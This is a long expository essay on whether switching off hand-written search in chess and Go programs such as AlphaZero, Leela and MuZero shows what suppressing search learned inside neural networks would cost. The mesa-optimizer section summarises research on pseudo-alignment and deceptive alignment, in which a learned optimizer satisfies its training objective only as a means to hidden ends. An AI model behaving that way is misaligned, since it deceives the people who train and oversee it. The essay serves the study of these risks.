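# Removing external search as a proxy for suppressing search learned inside neural networks

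## External search, internal search and the case for suppressing the internal kind

In artificial intelligence, search means choosing an action by trying out alternatives in advance. A chess program searches when it plays through thousands of continuations and then picks the move with the best prospects. For decades programmers wrote search procedures by hand. Newer systems, such as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, still use a hand-written procedure, but it calls a neural network to judge the positions it reaches. A network may also learn some ability to search on its own during training, without anyone having programmed it. Some AI safety researchers consider this a hazard because a system that searches for good plans needs some internal standard of what makes a plan good, and training may leave it with the wrong one. They have therefore suggested ways of building networks that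 are less likely to learn to search.

Most of the evidence on how much performance a network would lose if it were kept from searching internally comes from experiments on external, hand-written search. Researchers switch off the search program, let the network pick moves alone, and measure how much weaker the play becomes. Whether that result applies to internal search depends on some distinctions that everyday talk of "search" blurs.

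### Search as a loop

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses a chess puzzle that gives a small example of the procedure. It is White's turn, and the only winning move is knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate.

A search program would find the knight move by repeating a loop. It proposes candidates, say the knight move and a quieter rook move, and uses the rules of the game to predict what would follow each one. It then scores the resulting positions and chooses the candidate with the best score, assuming Black makes the reply that is worst for White. The prediction step can contain the whole loop again, because every reply opens up a new set of candidates. If the program stopped after Black's capture, it would count the knight as lost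 for nothing and reject the winning move, but if it searched one turn further, it would find the mate.

Looking further ahead takes much more computation. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, there are some 27,000 lines of play three turns deep and over 700 million six turns deep. No program can follow them all for long, so a practical search needs a way to choose which lines to examine and a way to score a position without playing the game to its end, both of which neural networks now provide.

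### Networks, tree search and Elo ratings

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers, and one such run is called a forward pass. In an ordinary feedforward network the number of layers is fixed, so a forward pass takes the same number of steps for a hard position as for an easy one. The network in the puzzle study, from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, has 15 layers and 109 million adjustable parameters.

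AlphaZero's network has two outputs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) writes the network as (**p**, v) = f_θ(s), where s is the position and θ is the network's weights. The vector **p** gives a probability for each move, and v estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The part that produces **p** is called the policy network and the part that produces v is called the value network, even when they share most of their layers.

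AlphaZero uses this network in Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible futures one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree, preferring moves with few visits so far, a high probability from the policy network and a high average value in the positions below them. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network runs once, and the new value estimate updates the averages along the path back to the start. After a set number of simulations (800 per move during AlphaZero's training), the program picks its move based on the visit counts. The name "Monte Carlo" comes from older versions that played random games to the end; AlphaZero uses the value estimate instead. In the knight puzzle, a policy network might give the sacrifice a low probability because it looks like a blunder. The search would still try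 it occasionally because of its low visit count, and once a simulation reached the checkmate, the move's average value would jump and the search would visit it more often.

So the search often ends up with better moves than the network proposed, and AlphaZero's training exploits this. Silver and colleagues adjust the weights to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game and **π** is the distribution over moves that the tree search produced. The first term pulls the value estimate towards actual results, and the last keeps the weights small. For a given **π**, the middle term is lowest when **p** equals **π**, so the network gradually learns to output in a single forward pass what took hundreds of simulations to compute.

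The general name for this is amortization. A network is trained to output directly what a search would have found, so most of the computation happens during training and little is needed afterwards. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) applied this to chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They had Stockfish 16, a leading conventional chess engine, evaluate every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken roughly 8,864 days on a single processor. They then trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations. The largest network plays strongly, though not as well as Stockfish.

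Comparisons of this sort usually come in Elo ratings, which convert a gap in rating into a forecast of results. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, a lead of 200 gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. (Silver and colleagues print the curve with e in place of 10. Read literally, their formula would give only 0.73 for a 400-point lead, but base 10 is the usual convention.) The formula uses only differences between ratings, so a rating has meaning only within a pool of opponents. For example, the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues is rated 2299 against bots and 2895 against humans on the same website. Draws are so common in high-level chess that they compress its Elo scale relative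 to Go's, which makes it hard to compare an Elo loss in one game with an Elo loss in the other.

### Where the search takes place

External search is a separate, hand-written procedure that tries out candidate actions and calls a neural network to evaluate them. The standard example is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) in AlphaZero. Internal search is computation learned inside a network that generates several candidate actions or plans, evaluates them and selects among them. It has the same parts as external search, but they exist only as patterns in the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute while producing an answer.

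Look-ahead is a weaker condition than internal search. A network looks ahead if it represents future moves of at least one line of play and uses them to choose the present move, whether or not it compares that line with any other. The term "internal planning" covers both look-ahead and internal search.

The literature also uses "internal search" in a competing sense. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) put a language model inside an MCTS controller. This is external search in the sense just given, even though the model also keeps track of the board and the legal moves. They then trained the model to work without the controller by writing out a search tree as text, one to three moves deep and two to five moves wide, followed by its final choice. They call this internal search because no outside program directs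 it. But the model writes the tree token by token, with a forward pass for each, and anyone can read it or cut it short. Internal search among activations leaves no such transcript, which is a large part of why it worries people.

A lookup table that lists one move for every position does not search, because reading off an entry doesn't involve generating candidate moves or evaluating them. This is true even if a week of tree search went into each entry, in which case the table only amortizes that search. Such a table is not feasible for chess, since almost every game soon reaches positions that no stored game contains. A network that plays those new positions well must have generalized somehow, and it could have done so by learning patterns that correlate with good moves or by learning to redo a little of the search.

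A thermostat doesn't search either, but for a different reason. It works toward a target temperature and corrects for the cold if someone opens a window, but it only reacts to events as they happen and never compares options. A missile that used a simple model of its target's motion and steered by formula would be closer to planning, but it wouldn't compare options either.

In a knight fork, a knight attacks two pieces at once. Jenner and colleagues point out that a network could learn to play forks from geometry alone, because they look a certain way on the board and are often good moves. Such a network recognizes the pattern and plays it without representing the capture that comes next. Another network might play the same fork because it has represented that capture. The two networks could play identical moves in every game, so telling them apart requires examining their internals. This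 can be done with a probe, a small model trained to read a given piece of information out of the activations, or by ablation, which means switching off or overwriting part of the network to see how its behaviour suffers.

Finally, a network that compares two lines of play is doing internal search. In the knight puzzle, it would represent the sacrifice through to checkmate, represent the quieter rook move and its consequences, and choose the sacrifice because it evaluates better. If it represented only the sacrifice and the mate, it would be looking ahead without searching. Jenner and colleagues make the same distinction. They claim that Leela's network looks ahead along a single line, but they don't test whether it compares lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that the same engine's network considers several sequences.

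The boundary of external search is also blurry. Ruoss and colleagues choose a move by running their evaluation network once for each legal move and taking the highest score. A strict reader could call that an external search one move deep. Schultz and colleagues explain that Stockfish also breaks the tie when the top five moves all have an estimated win probability above 99%, because the network might otherwise play aimlessly in positions it has already won. The custom is still to call such a system searchless, since outside those won positions the hand-written part never follows a line of play past its first move. This does little harm as long as readers remember that the system still relies on some hand-written comparison and occasionally on a real search engine.

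### Mesa-optimizers

The standard argument for suppressing internal search comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of outputs, plans or the like for elements that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Because this definition depends on what happens inside the system, a bottle cap is not an optimizer. It reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no optimization algorithm, and the optimizing was done by its designer.

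Training is an optimizer by this definition, since it searches through possible weights for those that score well. If the resulting network is also an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below". The base objective is the one the programmers wrote down, and the mesa-objective is the one the network uses in its own search. Nobody specifies the mesa-objective directly, because training selects networks by their behavior.

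Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to find the door in a maze where every door is red. Pursuing doors and pursuing red things earn the same score in training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may competently navigate to a red object instead of a door. They call this pseudo-alignment. They are most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer with some other objective models the training objective and satisfies it as a means to its own ends. One response would be to work out how to give mesa-optimizers the right objective. They also raise the possibility of preventing mesa-optimizers from arising at all, which is the idea behind the suppression proposals.

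Why would training produce a mesa-optimizer in the first place? One reason they give is compression: a short procedure for finding good moves can replace a very long list of good moves. Another is variety, and for this they offer a small model. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a policy of its own. Training supplies P bits of optimization, where one bit cuts the remaining options in half. It costs f(x) of those bits to produce a network that can do x bits of optimization for itself at run time, and whatever is left has to be spread over all N situations. Each situation then gets

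(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that training picks the x that makes this sum largest. Some invented numbers show how it behaves. Let P be 1,000 and let f(x) = x², so that the best x is N/2. With 10 kinds of situation, a network that does no optimizing at run time gets 100 bits per situation and the best network gets 102.5, which is hardly worth having. With 60 kinds the figures are 16.7 and 31.7. Hubinger and colleagues say plainly that the model rests on questionable simplifications. Still, if it is even roughly right, the price of forbidding internal search depends on how varied the task is, and a figure from one board game will not transfer to messier work.

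### The dispute over the definition

The definition soon drew criticism. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) argued that the word "optimizer" covers two clusters of things. A selection process can try many options, get feedback on each and keep the best. A control process gets one run at the world and has to steer as it goes, like the thermostat or the missile. Hubinger and colleagues' definition includes only selection. Demski does not call this a mistake, but he doubts that it is obviously the right choice, because powerful controllers can fall outside the definition. Plants, for instance, achieve complicated ends in complicated environments with no apparent target represented anywhere. A learned controller like this might be badly misaligned yet contain no search to suppress, although Demski thinks it would be less likely to go wrong through explicitly planned treachery. Chess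 programs belong to both clusters. Playing a game is a control problem because each move is final, but the best known way to solve it is to run a selection process inside the program.

In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) raise a different concern, that learned search may look nothing like textbook algorithms, which generate candidate solutions, evaluate them and refine them. Strong human players seldom work that way for long. They see groups of pieces as units and look for threats that any good plan must deal with, so they may be considering constraints on a plan rather than moves. A network that worked similarly could be doing a lot of search even if a probe for candidate moves found nothing. Loosening the definition of search does not help much, because an image classifier also narrows a huge range of possibilities to one answer, layer by layer, and few people would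 call that dangerous optimization. A network might also contain nothing that should be called search, only what NicholasKees and janus call "a giant bag of heuristics".

The 2019 definition fits this last possibility worst. Imagine a chess network made of thousands of overlapping pattern detectors, a few of which detect consequences two moves ahead in certain kinds of position. It has no separate search routine and no single place where an objective is written down. Whether it is a mesa-optimizer seems to be a matter of degree, but the definition requires a yes or a no. Hubinger and colleagues concede part of this, saying that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists and that it would be hard to judge whether a given model is one. This creates a practical problem for anyone hoping to suppress search, since a strict reading might leave nothing to remove from such a network and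 a broad one might remove much of what it knows about chess. Narrower notions such as look-ahead avoid some of this difficulty, because one can at least test whether a network represents a particular future move and whether its choice changes when that representation is removed.

### Designs that might discourage internal search

Hubinger and colleagues hypothesized that several features of a training set-up could make mesa-optimizers less likely. They argued from theory rather than running experiments, partly because they expected mesa-optimizers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

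The most discussed way to suppress internal search is a penalty on computation time. Because searching at run time is slow, penalizing every step the network takes favors working out useful rules of thumb during training and storing them, rather than leaving the network to search. A penalty on the network's description length should have the opposite effect, since a search procedure is a compact substitute for many stored answers. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that the smallest or shallowest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer, though they label this speculative.

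"Risks from Learned Optimization" also warns that the time penalty is "a double-edged sword". If a mesa-optimizer arises despite the penalty, it needs much more computation to work out how each action serves the base objective than to pursue a convenient proxy. The paper's example is human evolution. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to reason that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who simply dislikes pain can skip that reasoning. A time penalty therefore favours proxies, and a mesa-optimizer that pursues a proxy is pseudo-aligned. The penalty might produce fewer mesa-optimizers but make those that do arise more likely to be pseudo-aligned.

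Removing the network's memory between steps limits internal search in a similar way. A network that can store intermediate results can spread a long calculation over many steps, which gives a complicated search more time to finish. Without memory, the network must complete each calculation between receiving an input and producing the next output.

Another option is to restrict the set of algorithms that training can reach. A lookup table is the extreme case, since it learns each answer independently and so can never be a mesa-optimizer. Recurrent networks are far less restricted because they feed their own activations back in and can run the same computation repeatedly. A smaller network has room for fewer algorithms, but it is also under more pressure to compress its knowledge, and search is compact. It may also be too small to represent the intended objective accurately. Hubinger and colleagues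 apply the same idea to tasks, suggesting that many systems, each trained on a narrow task, might need less internal search than one general system.

Lastly, the designers can build the optimization in by hand. If a programmer supplies a strong search procedure and the network only has to supply the objective or the evaluations, there is less benefit in the network learning its own search. The paper's example is hard-coded Monte Carlo tree search. This effect is somewhat doubtful in a system like AlphaZero, because the training loss rewards the policy network for reproducing the tree search's output in a single pass, and a little internal search might be a good way to do that. The proposal still matters because it treats external search as a replacement for internal search, something to add when one wants less of the internal kind.

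### The proxy inference

Anyone weighing these measures will want to know what they would cost, and the comparison between systems with and without a search program seems to offer a ready answer. Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The proposed measures would keep a network from searching.
2. A system whose search program has been switched off shows how well a system performs without search.
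3. So the performance lost when the search program goes off estimates what the measures would cost.

"Search" has two meanings in this argument. The proposed measures are meant to suppress internal search, but the program that was switched off did external search. The argument therefore depends on an unstated premise that a network running without its search program does no internal search, or at least no more than a network built under the proposed measures would.

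A question on the online forum LessWrong shows how easy it is to confuse external search with internal search. In *Is AlphaZero any good without the tree search?*, Steven Byrnes (2019) asked whether the fully trained AlphaZero would play at a professional, amateur or child level if the MCTS were turned off and it played whatever move the policy network liked best. Byrnes posted this on 30 June, within weeks of the paper on learned optimization, and added in brackets that the answer would be a fun little data point on "how powerful an AI can be with and without mesa-optimization", but derived no estimate from it. The replies dealt with playing strength. One put the bare network of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, about 100 Elo points below a program that had beaten a professional Go player, and others argued over whether an International Master in chess counts as an amateur. These are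 good answers to the question about tree search, but they are data on AI without mesa-optimization only if the bare network contains no mesa-optimizer.

There is some reason to assume so. As NicholasKees and janus note, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models and the Leela network above) passes information only upwards through its layers, which strictly limits how many steps it can take in sequence. It must also learn a repeated subroutine separately in each place it uses it. A 15-layer network cannot run 800 simulations when each depends on the ones before.

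A network could search internally without copying MCTS. Following two or three promising lines for a few moves would satisfy the definition, and a 15-layer network might have room for that. Hubinger and colleagues, whose paper supplies the reasons for wanting suppression, wrote that if someone managed to train a plain network to play chess well with no search program around it, the network "plausibly would have to learn to internally perform something like a tree search". If they are right, switching off the search program leaves the learned search running, and the drop in Elo measures what the hand-written search adds to it. That drop differs from the performance lost by suppressing internal search, which is the gap between the best network that given resources can train and the best network without internal planning that the same resources can train.

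## What stays in a system when its external search is switched off

Ruoss and colleagues ran a chess tournament to rank their own transformer against existing engines, and it produced the best-known figures for game-playing systems with and without their search programs. They entered AlphaZero and its open-source counterpart, Leela Chess Zero, in several configurations. AlphaZero reached 2470 Elo with 400 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search per move, and 1777 when its policy network chose moves alone. Leela reached 2858 with the same number of simulations and 2292 without them.

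The Elo formula turns these gaps into expected results. AlphaZero's gap is 693 points, which gives the bare network

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(693/400)) ≈ 0.018

or about 2 points from 100 games against the full program. Leela's gap of 566 points gives its network about 4 points from 100. These are crushing defeats, and it is easy to see why someone might read them as the price of doing without search. To know what they really measure, one has to look at what changed between the two arms of each comparison and what stayed in place.

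### Same weights, two ways of choosing a move

Ruoss and colleagues limited AlphaZero's search to a single node for the policy-only arm. The program evaluated the current position once and played the move with the highest probability. Both arms used the same weights, so the comparison isolates what tree search adds to a trained network at play time.

Even this gap has no fixed size. Four hundred simulations is little search for AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues report examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, or 400 in a two-hundredth of a second. More simulations would presumably widen the gap. The pool of opponents also matters. In the first version of their paper, issued as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss and colleagues rated AlphaZero at 2502 with search and 1620 without it, a gap of 882 points that gives the version without search an expected score of 0.6%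 against the other. The gap in the revised version differs by 189 points, although the first version gives margins of error of only around 20 points for these ratings. Both versions describe the AlphaZero agents in much the same way and rate the 270-million-parameter transformer at 2299. The likeliest reason for the change is that the revised tournament had more entrants, including three configurations of Leela.

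### A search one move deep

Ruoss and colleagues also tested AlphaZero with only its value network. A value network cannot propose a move, so hand-written code listed every legal move, worked out the resulting positions, ran the value network on each, and picked the best move. In the first version of the tournament, this agent reached a rating of 1853, 233 points above the policy network. It solved 82.1% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 61.0% for the policy network and 95.8% for the full program.

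The paper's table lists the value-only agent as one that does not search, but the hand-written code runs the whole search loop once. With AlphaZero, this agent also took much longer than the policy network. On a thousand opening positions, the policy network took an average of 4.5 milliseconds per move, the value-only agent 127 and the full tree search 293. With Leela, the value-only agent and the 400-simulation search both took about 117 milliseconds, partly because the value-only agent evaluated its positions one after another.

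The 270-million-parameter transformer is the paper's main example of chess without search. It belongs to the same family because outside code has it score every legal move in turn. Each score is the average of a probability distribution over 128 bins of win percentage.

The system depends heavily on this outside code. Stockfish supplied no values for illegal moves, so training never corrected the network's scores for them. Without the legal-move filter, the network picked a legal move in only 0.5% of ordinary test positions. Ruoss and colleagues also added a hand-written rule for draws by repetition. If a move would bring about the same position for the third time, the rule sets that move's win percentage to 50.

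Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to name the best move in a single pass, which removes the enumeration of legal moves. When they compared 9-million-parameter networks trained on the same number of games, the move-scoring network was 492 Elo points stronger than the move-naming one. However, a position typically has about 30 legal moves, so the move-scoring network had roughly 30 times as many training examples. When both networks had the same number of examples, the lead fell to 252 points. They suspect that much of this remaining gap comes from training rather than from enumeration during play, because a network that learns only the best move gets no information about how bad the others are.

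The transformer does no tree search when it plays, but it learned everything it can do from move values that Stockfish found by searching.

They also warn that comparing one engine with another "comes with a lot of caveats". AlphaZero receives the history of the game and learned by playing against itself, whereas the transformer receives only the current position and learned from labelled examples. The gap between the transformer's 2299 and AlphaZero's 2470 therefore reflects differences in input, training method, network size and data as well as search. Comparing an engine with and without search, using the same weights, avoids this problem.

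One of their smaller experiments gives some evidence about what such a network might compute in place of search. They varied the number of layers while holding the number of parameters fixed, reasoning that a transformer could spread a step-by-step computation across its layers. The network with two layers solved 54.7% of the puzzles, the one with four solved 40.5%, and those with eight, sixteen and thirty-two solved 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5%. The jump between four and eight layers is what one would expect if good play needs several steps in sequence, but many tasks that involve no planning also need depth. Examining a network's internal computations is a better test, and Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in a Leela network with the tree search off.

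### How search results become training targets

A policy network playing alone can still owe a great deal to search, and AlphaZero's training loop makes clear how. It runs as follows:

1. The network starts with random weights.
2. The program plays games against itself. Before each move it runs a tree search, and the visit counts at the root of the tree determine the move.
3. For every position, the program stores the visit counts. When the game ends, it stores the result.
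4. Training adjusts the weights so that the policy output moves toward the visit counts and the value output moves toward the result.
5. The adjusted network goes back into the search, and the cycle starts again.

The conversion in step 4 is simple. If the search visited move a N(a) times, the training target for that move is

π(a) = N(a)^(1/T) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/T)

With the temperature T set to 1, the target is the move's share of all visits. Suppose the policy network gives a knight sacrifice a probability of 5%, and the search, after finding a forced mate, makes 600 of its 800 visits to that move. The target is then 0.75. For the loss function AlphaZero uses, the gradient on the network's raw score for a move equals the network's probability minus the target, here 0.05 − 0.75 = −0.70. The update therefore raises the sacrifice's score sharply, and it changes weights that also affect the scores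 in similar positions. After many such updates, the network may propose such sacrifices without any search.

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, the paper on AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero, describes a training loop in which the improved network strengthens the tree search, which then selects better moves for the next round of training. Leela's training works the same way. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), training fits Leela's policy output to the search's visit counts at the root and its value output to the game's final result.

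Search affects the value network as well, though less directly. The network learns from the results of games in which both sides searched before every move. It therefore estimates which side would win if both searched, which may differ from which side would win if neither did. Search also determines which positions come up in those games.

How well a teacher plays with search seems to matter more for training students than the network inside it. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained new networks for Leela on a fixed collection of self-play games, in which an older network had searched 600 nodes per move. In early trials, they also compared training games generated by two different kinds of network. The resulting students were almost equally strong, which Monroe and colleagues took as a sign that the teacher's strength with search is what matters.

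### MuZero with search removed one use at a time

Switching off tree search at play time leaves all of this in the weights. Measuring how much it contributes requires an experiment that also removes search during training, and DeepMind researchers ran one on MuZero, AlphaZero's successor. MuZero learns a model of its environment instead of receiving the rules. The model has three functions. The first turns observations into a hidden state, the second predicts the next hidden state and the reward for any action, and the third outputs a policy and a value for each hidden state. MuZero's tree search runs inside this model.

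In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separate three uses of MuZero's search. It computes the targets the policy learns from, chooses actions during training (which determines the situations the agent learns from), and chooses actions at test time. They trained five variants that differ in which of these uses they keep, and scored them on a scale where 0 is an untrained agent and 100 is full MuZero.

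| Variant | Policy targets | Actions in training | Actions at test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | search one step deep | policy alone | policy alone | 46.7 |
| Learn | tree search | policy alone | policy alone | 68.5 |
| Data | search one step deep | tree search | policy alone | 66.7 |
| Learn+Data | tree search | tree search | policy alone | 90.3 |
| Learn+Data+Eval (full MuZero) | tree search | tree search | tree search | 100 |

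Using tree search for both purposes in training raises the median from 46.7 to 90.3. Adding it at test time raises the median another 9.7 points, to 100. Most of the gain from search in this study therefore came from its use in training, and an experimenter who switched it off only at test time would have missed that part.

The One-Step variant still uses some search, because it compares actions one step ahead to compute its targets. Its model also learns to predict only one step into the future, while the other variants' models learn to predict five. The 43.6-point gap between One-Step and Learn+Data therefore reflects both deeper search and a model trained over longer stretches. Hamrick and colleagues did not test a version with no search at all. It might score below 46.7, or it might do about as well with a different learning method.

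The medians also hide large differences among the eight tasks. Two are Atari video games, Hero and Ms. Pacman, and a third, Minipacman, is a toy version of Ms. Pacman with changing mazes. Three are control problems with simulated bodies: swinging up a double pendulum (Acrobot), running (Cheetah) and standing (Humanoid). The other two are Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and Go on a small 9×9 board.

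| Task | Learn+Data | Data | Learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 100.3 | 109.4 | 91.9 |
| Minipacman | 96.8 | 104.9 | 67.6 |
| Cheetah | 94.8 | 75.7 | 88.8 |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5 | 57.7 | 46.0 |
| Sokoban | 88.1 | 0.0 | 69.4 |
| Humanoid | 87.7 | 86.2 | 77.3 |
| 9×9 Go | 55.5 | 34.5 | 48.8 |
| Acrobot | 32.6 | 27.7 | −0.1 |

In six of the eight tasks, an agent trained with search and tested without it keeps at least 87% of full MuZero's score. The exceptions are Acrobot, where the reward falls from 620 to 203, and Go, where the share of games won against a program of strong amateur level falls from 72% to 40%. Chess resembles Go in this respect, so board games may be unusually dependent on search at test time, and they supply most of the evidence on switching off search.

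In a separate test, Hamrick and colleagues ran fully trained MuZero agents without search, and performance fell by 7.4 percentage points. This test covered seven of the eight tasks and left out Go, where one would expect a larger drop, so the figure should not be applied to all eight.

More search at test time did not reliably help. Performance with 625 simulations per action was slightly worse than with the baseline of 10 to 50, possibly because errors in the learned model build up over long imagined sequences. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which tries all actions in turn and ignores the policy network, performance collapsed. In Sokoban the agent did far worse than the policy alone, even when it searched with a perfect simulator. They attribute this to the value network, which makes large errors in situations that the policy would rarely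 enter but breadth-first search does. MCTS avoids this problem because the policy network keeps it close to familiar situations. The benefit of an external search therefore depends partly on the network it calls.

Search depth during training mattered less than one might expect. Agents trained with searches only two steps deep performed reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper trees still improved performance in Go. A network can apparently learn a lot from shallow searches repeated over millions of situations.

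### Several treatments under one name

"MuZero without search" can refer to different setups, and their scores in Sokoban vary widely. An agent that has search removed only at test time scores 88. An agent that also gathers its training data without search scores 69. An agent that gathers data with search but computes its targets from a single step, and acts without search at test time, scores 0.

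Search supplied the training targets for both AlphaZero's policy network and the chess transformer of Ruoss and colleagues. AlphaZero's network learned from its own tree search, on positions that arose in searched games, and picks a move in one forward pass. The transformer learned from another program's search, on positions taken mostly from human games, and picks a move by comparing scores for all legal moves. Researchers have also trained agents with no search program at any stage, notably in Sokoban, and those results form a separate category.

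A clear report would state where the learning targets came from, who or what chose the situations in the training data, and how the system picks its action in the test. The usual table comparing results with and without search covers only the last of these.

### Absorbing a slow procedure into the weights

Perhaps it makes no difference how a network acquired its abilities, so long as it now works without search. Recent work on a related kind of training suggests that it matters a great deal when the question is what a system could have become without the slow procedure. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, study how networks take over computations that they first carried out in many explicit steps. Let h_θ be the function that a network with weights θ computes, and let P(h_θ) be the result of a slower procedure that calls this network, possibly many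 times. New weights θ′ internalize the procedure if

h_θ′(x) = P(h_θ)(x) for every input x

and the new network needs less time than the old procedure. Tsilivis and colleagues name AlphaGo Zero, along with Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959, as systems that learned by internalizing the results of a search. By the letter of the definition such learning is only partial, because the bare network and the full program would have to agree on every position. AlphaZero's 693-point gap means that they often don't. The definition also requires the old and new networks to belong to the same class, which excludes the transformer that learned from Stockfish. That is distillation, the transfer of one system's behaviour into a different kind of system.

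Tsilivis and colleagues used a task much simpler than chess. A counter starts at some number, adds each new input, and wraps round at a fixed limit. With a limit of 7 and a start at 0, the inputs 3, 5 and 6 take the counter to 3, then 1, then 0. The network has to name the final state after 15 to 25 inputs. They trained small transformers in three ways: on the final answer alone, on sequences that write out every intermediate state, and on written-out sequences from which they gradually removed the intermediate states.

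Training failed when it used only the final answer, but worked when all the states were written out. Gradually removing the written states often produced networks that gave the right answer without writing anything down, although they had the same architecture as the networks that had failed.

If one of the successful networks cannot write intermediate states, its accuracy on familiar kinds of input stays above 95%. But it would not have learned the task without those states in training, so comparing the trained network with and without them misses their contribution to learning. Similarly, a chess network's strength with its search off does not show how strong it would have become if no search had ever supplied its training data.

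Tsilivis and colleagues prove a result of this kind for another task, parity, in which the network must determine whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. A simplified one-layer transformer can learn this in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the length of the input, provided training begins with the running parities written out and then removes them one by one. Learning parity directly from examples is computationally hard under standard assumptions. The proof fixes part of the network in advance and rounds the weights after each phase, so it is a demonstration of principle, and neither task involves search. But it shows that a network can reach a one-pass solution that direct training would not have found in reasonable time.

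Tsilivis and colleagues also found that the internalized networks did much worse than the step-by-step ones on inputs from a different distribution. If the same holds for chess, a policy network would fall further behind the full program in unusual positions than we would expect from its average rating. This is a conjecture, since they did not test any games.

The other finding is that, for the same number of parameters, wide networks internalized the task more reliably than deep ones, and some networks with a single layer managed it. The single-layer networks must have learned a parallel shortcut, because one layer can't carry out 15 or more steps in sequence. A network can therefore learn to produce the results of a long procedure without copying its steps. It remains open whether AlphaZero's or Leela's policy network contains a smaller search of its own, shortcuts that reach the same moves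 another way, or some of each.

### Searchless chess beyond imitation

The strongest single-pass chess networks learn by imitating a search, but Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, give two reasons to think this is not the best training for playing without one. First, the search's visit counts are only a rough guide to the move that would win most often for a player who cannot search afterwards. A sharp sacrifice, for instance, may be right only for a program that will calculate every reply. Second, the training positions come from games between searching players, and a network playing without search makes different mistakes and so reaches different positions.

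To correct for this, they let a network from the Leela project play against itself without tree search and adjusted it according to the outcomes. They started from Leela's released Chessformer network, which had learned from search visit counts. At each step the fine-tuning compares the value estimate before a move with the estimate after it, and makes the move more likely if the position turned out better than expected. Left to itself, this kind of training tends to narrow down to a few moves and stop trying others. Miłosz and colleagues therefore added a penalty,

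β · Σ_a π_base(a) · log(π_base(a) / π_θ(a))

where π_base is the original network's distribution over moves, π_θ is the current one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum becomes large if the current network gives almost no probability to a move that the original network rated highly.

After about 2,000 training steps, the best version was 16.6 Elo points stronger than the original network, with a margin of error of 8.3. In 1,000 games against the original, it won 361, drew 318 and lost 321, a score of 52%. Miłosz and colleagues acknowledge that some of this small gain may be luck, because they picked the best of many configurations.

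The experiment removes search from the last stage of training but keeps most of what search contributed earlier, so it is not evidence about chess learned without search. The starting weights came from imitating a search, and the penalty kept the new network close to them. Fine-tuning mostly promoted good moves that the original network already ranked near the top. In 71% of the puzzles the original network failed, the correct move was its second choice. Fine-tuning solved none of the puzzles where the original network had given the solution less than about 5% probability.

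As a control, Miłosz and colleagues also trained the same network directly on chess puzzles. It solved 96.8% of a large test set, up from 93.9%, but lost about 258 Elo points in actual play. A change in training can therefore raise puzzle scores while making the network a much weaker player, even though puzzles seem a natural test of planning because most have a single winning line. Anyone measuring the effect of removing planning cannot simply treat a loss on one of these measures as evidence of a loss on the other.

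### Whether newer ratings replace those of 2024

The searchless ratings in the 2024 table are no longer the best available. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) had already reported 2347 for an early Chessformer choosing moves from its policy and 2385 when it scored every legal move, though they took their AlphaZero ratings from the first version of the table. In May 2026, Monroe and colleagues played a new tournament using the same method, again fixing the 270-million-parameter transformer's rating at 2299. Their 191-million-parameter network reached 2374 from its policy alone and 2466 with one-step enumeration. The policy-only agent needs about 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move, compared with 427 billion for the 270-million-parameter transformer.

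The absolute level of such ratings is uncertain. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for these networks because nearly all the evidence from games against humans comes from online blitz, where ratings are well above over-the-board ratings, and because no one has tested the networks at classical time controls.

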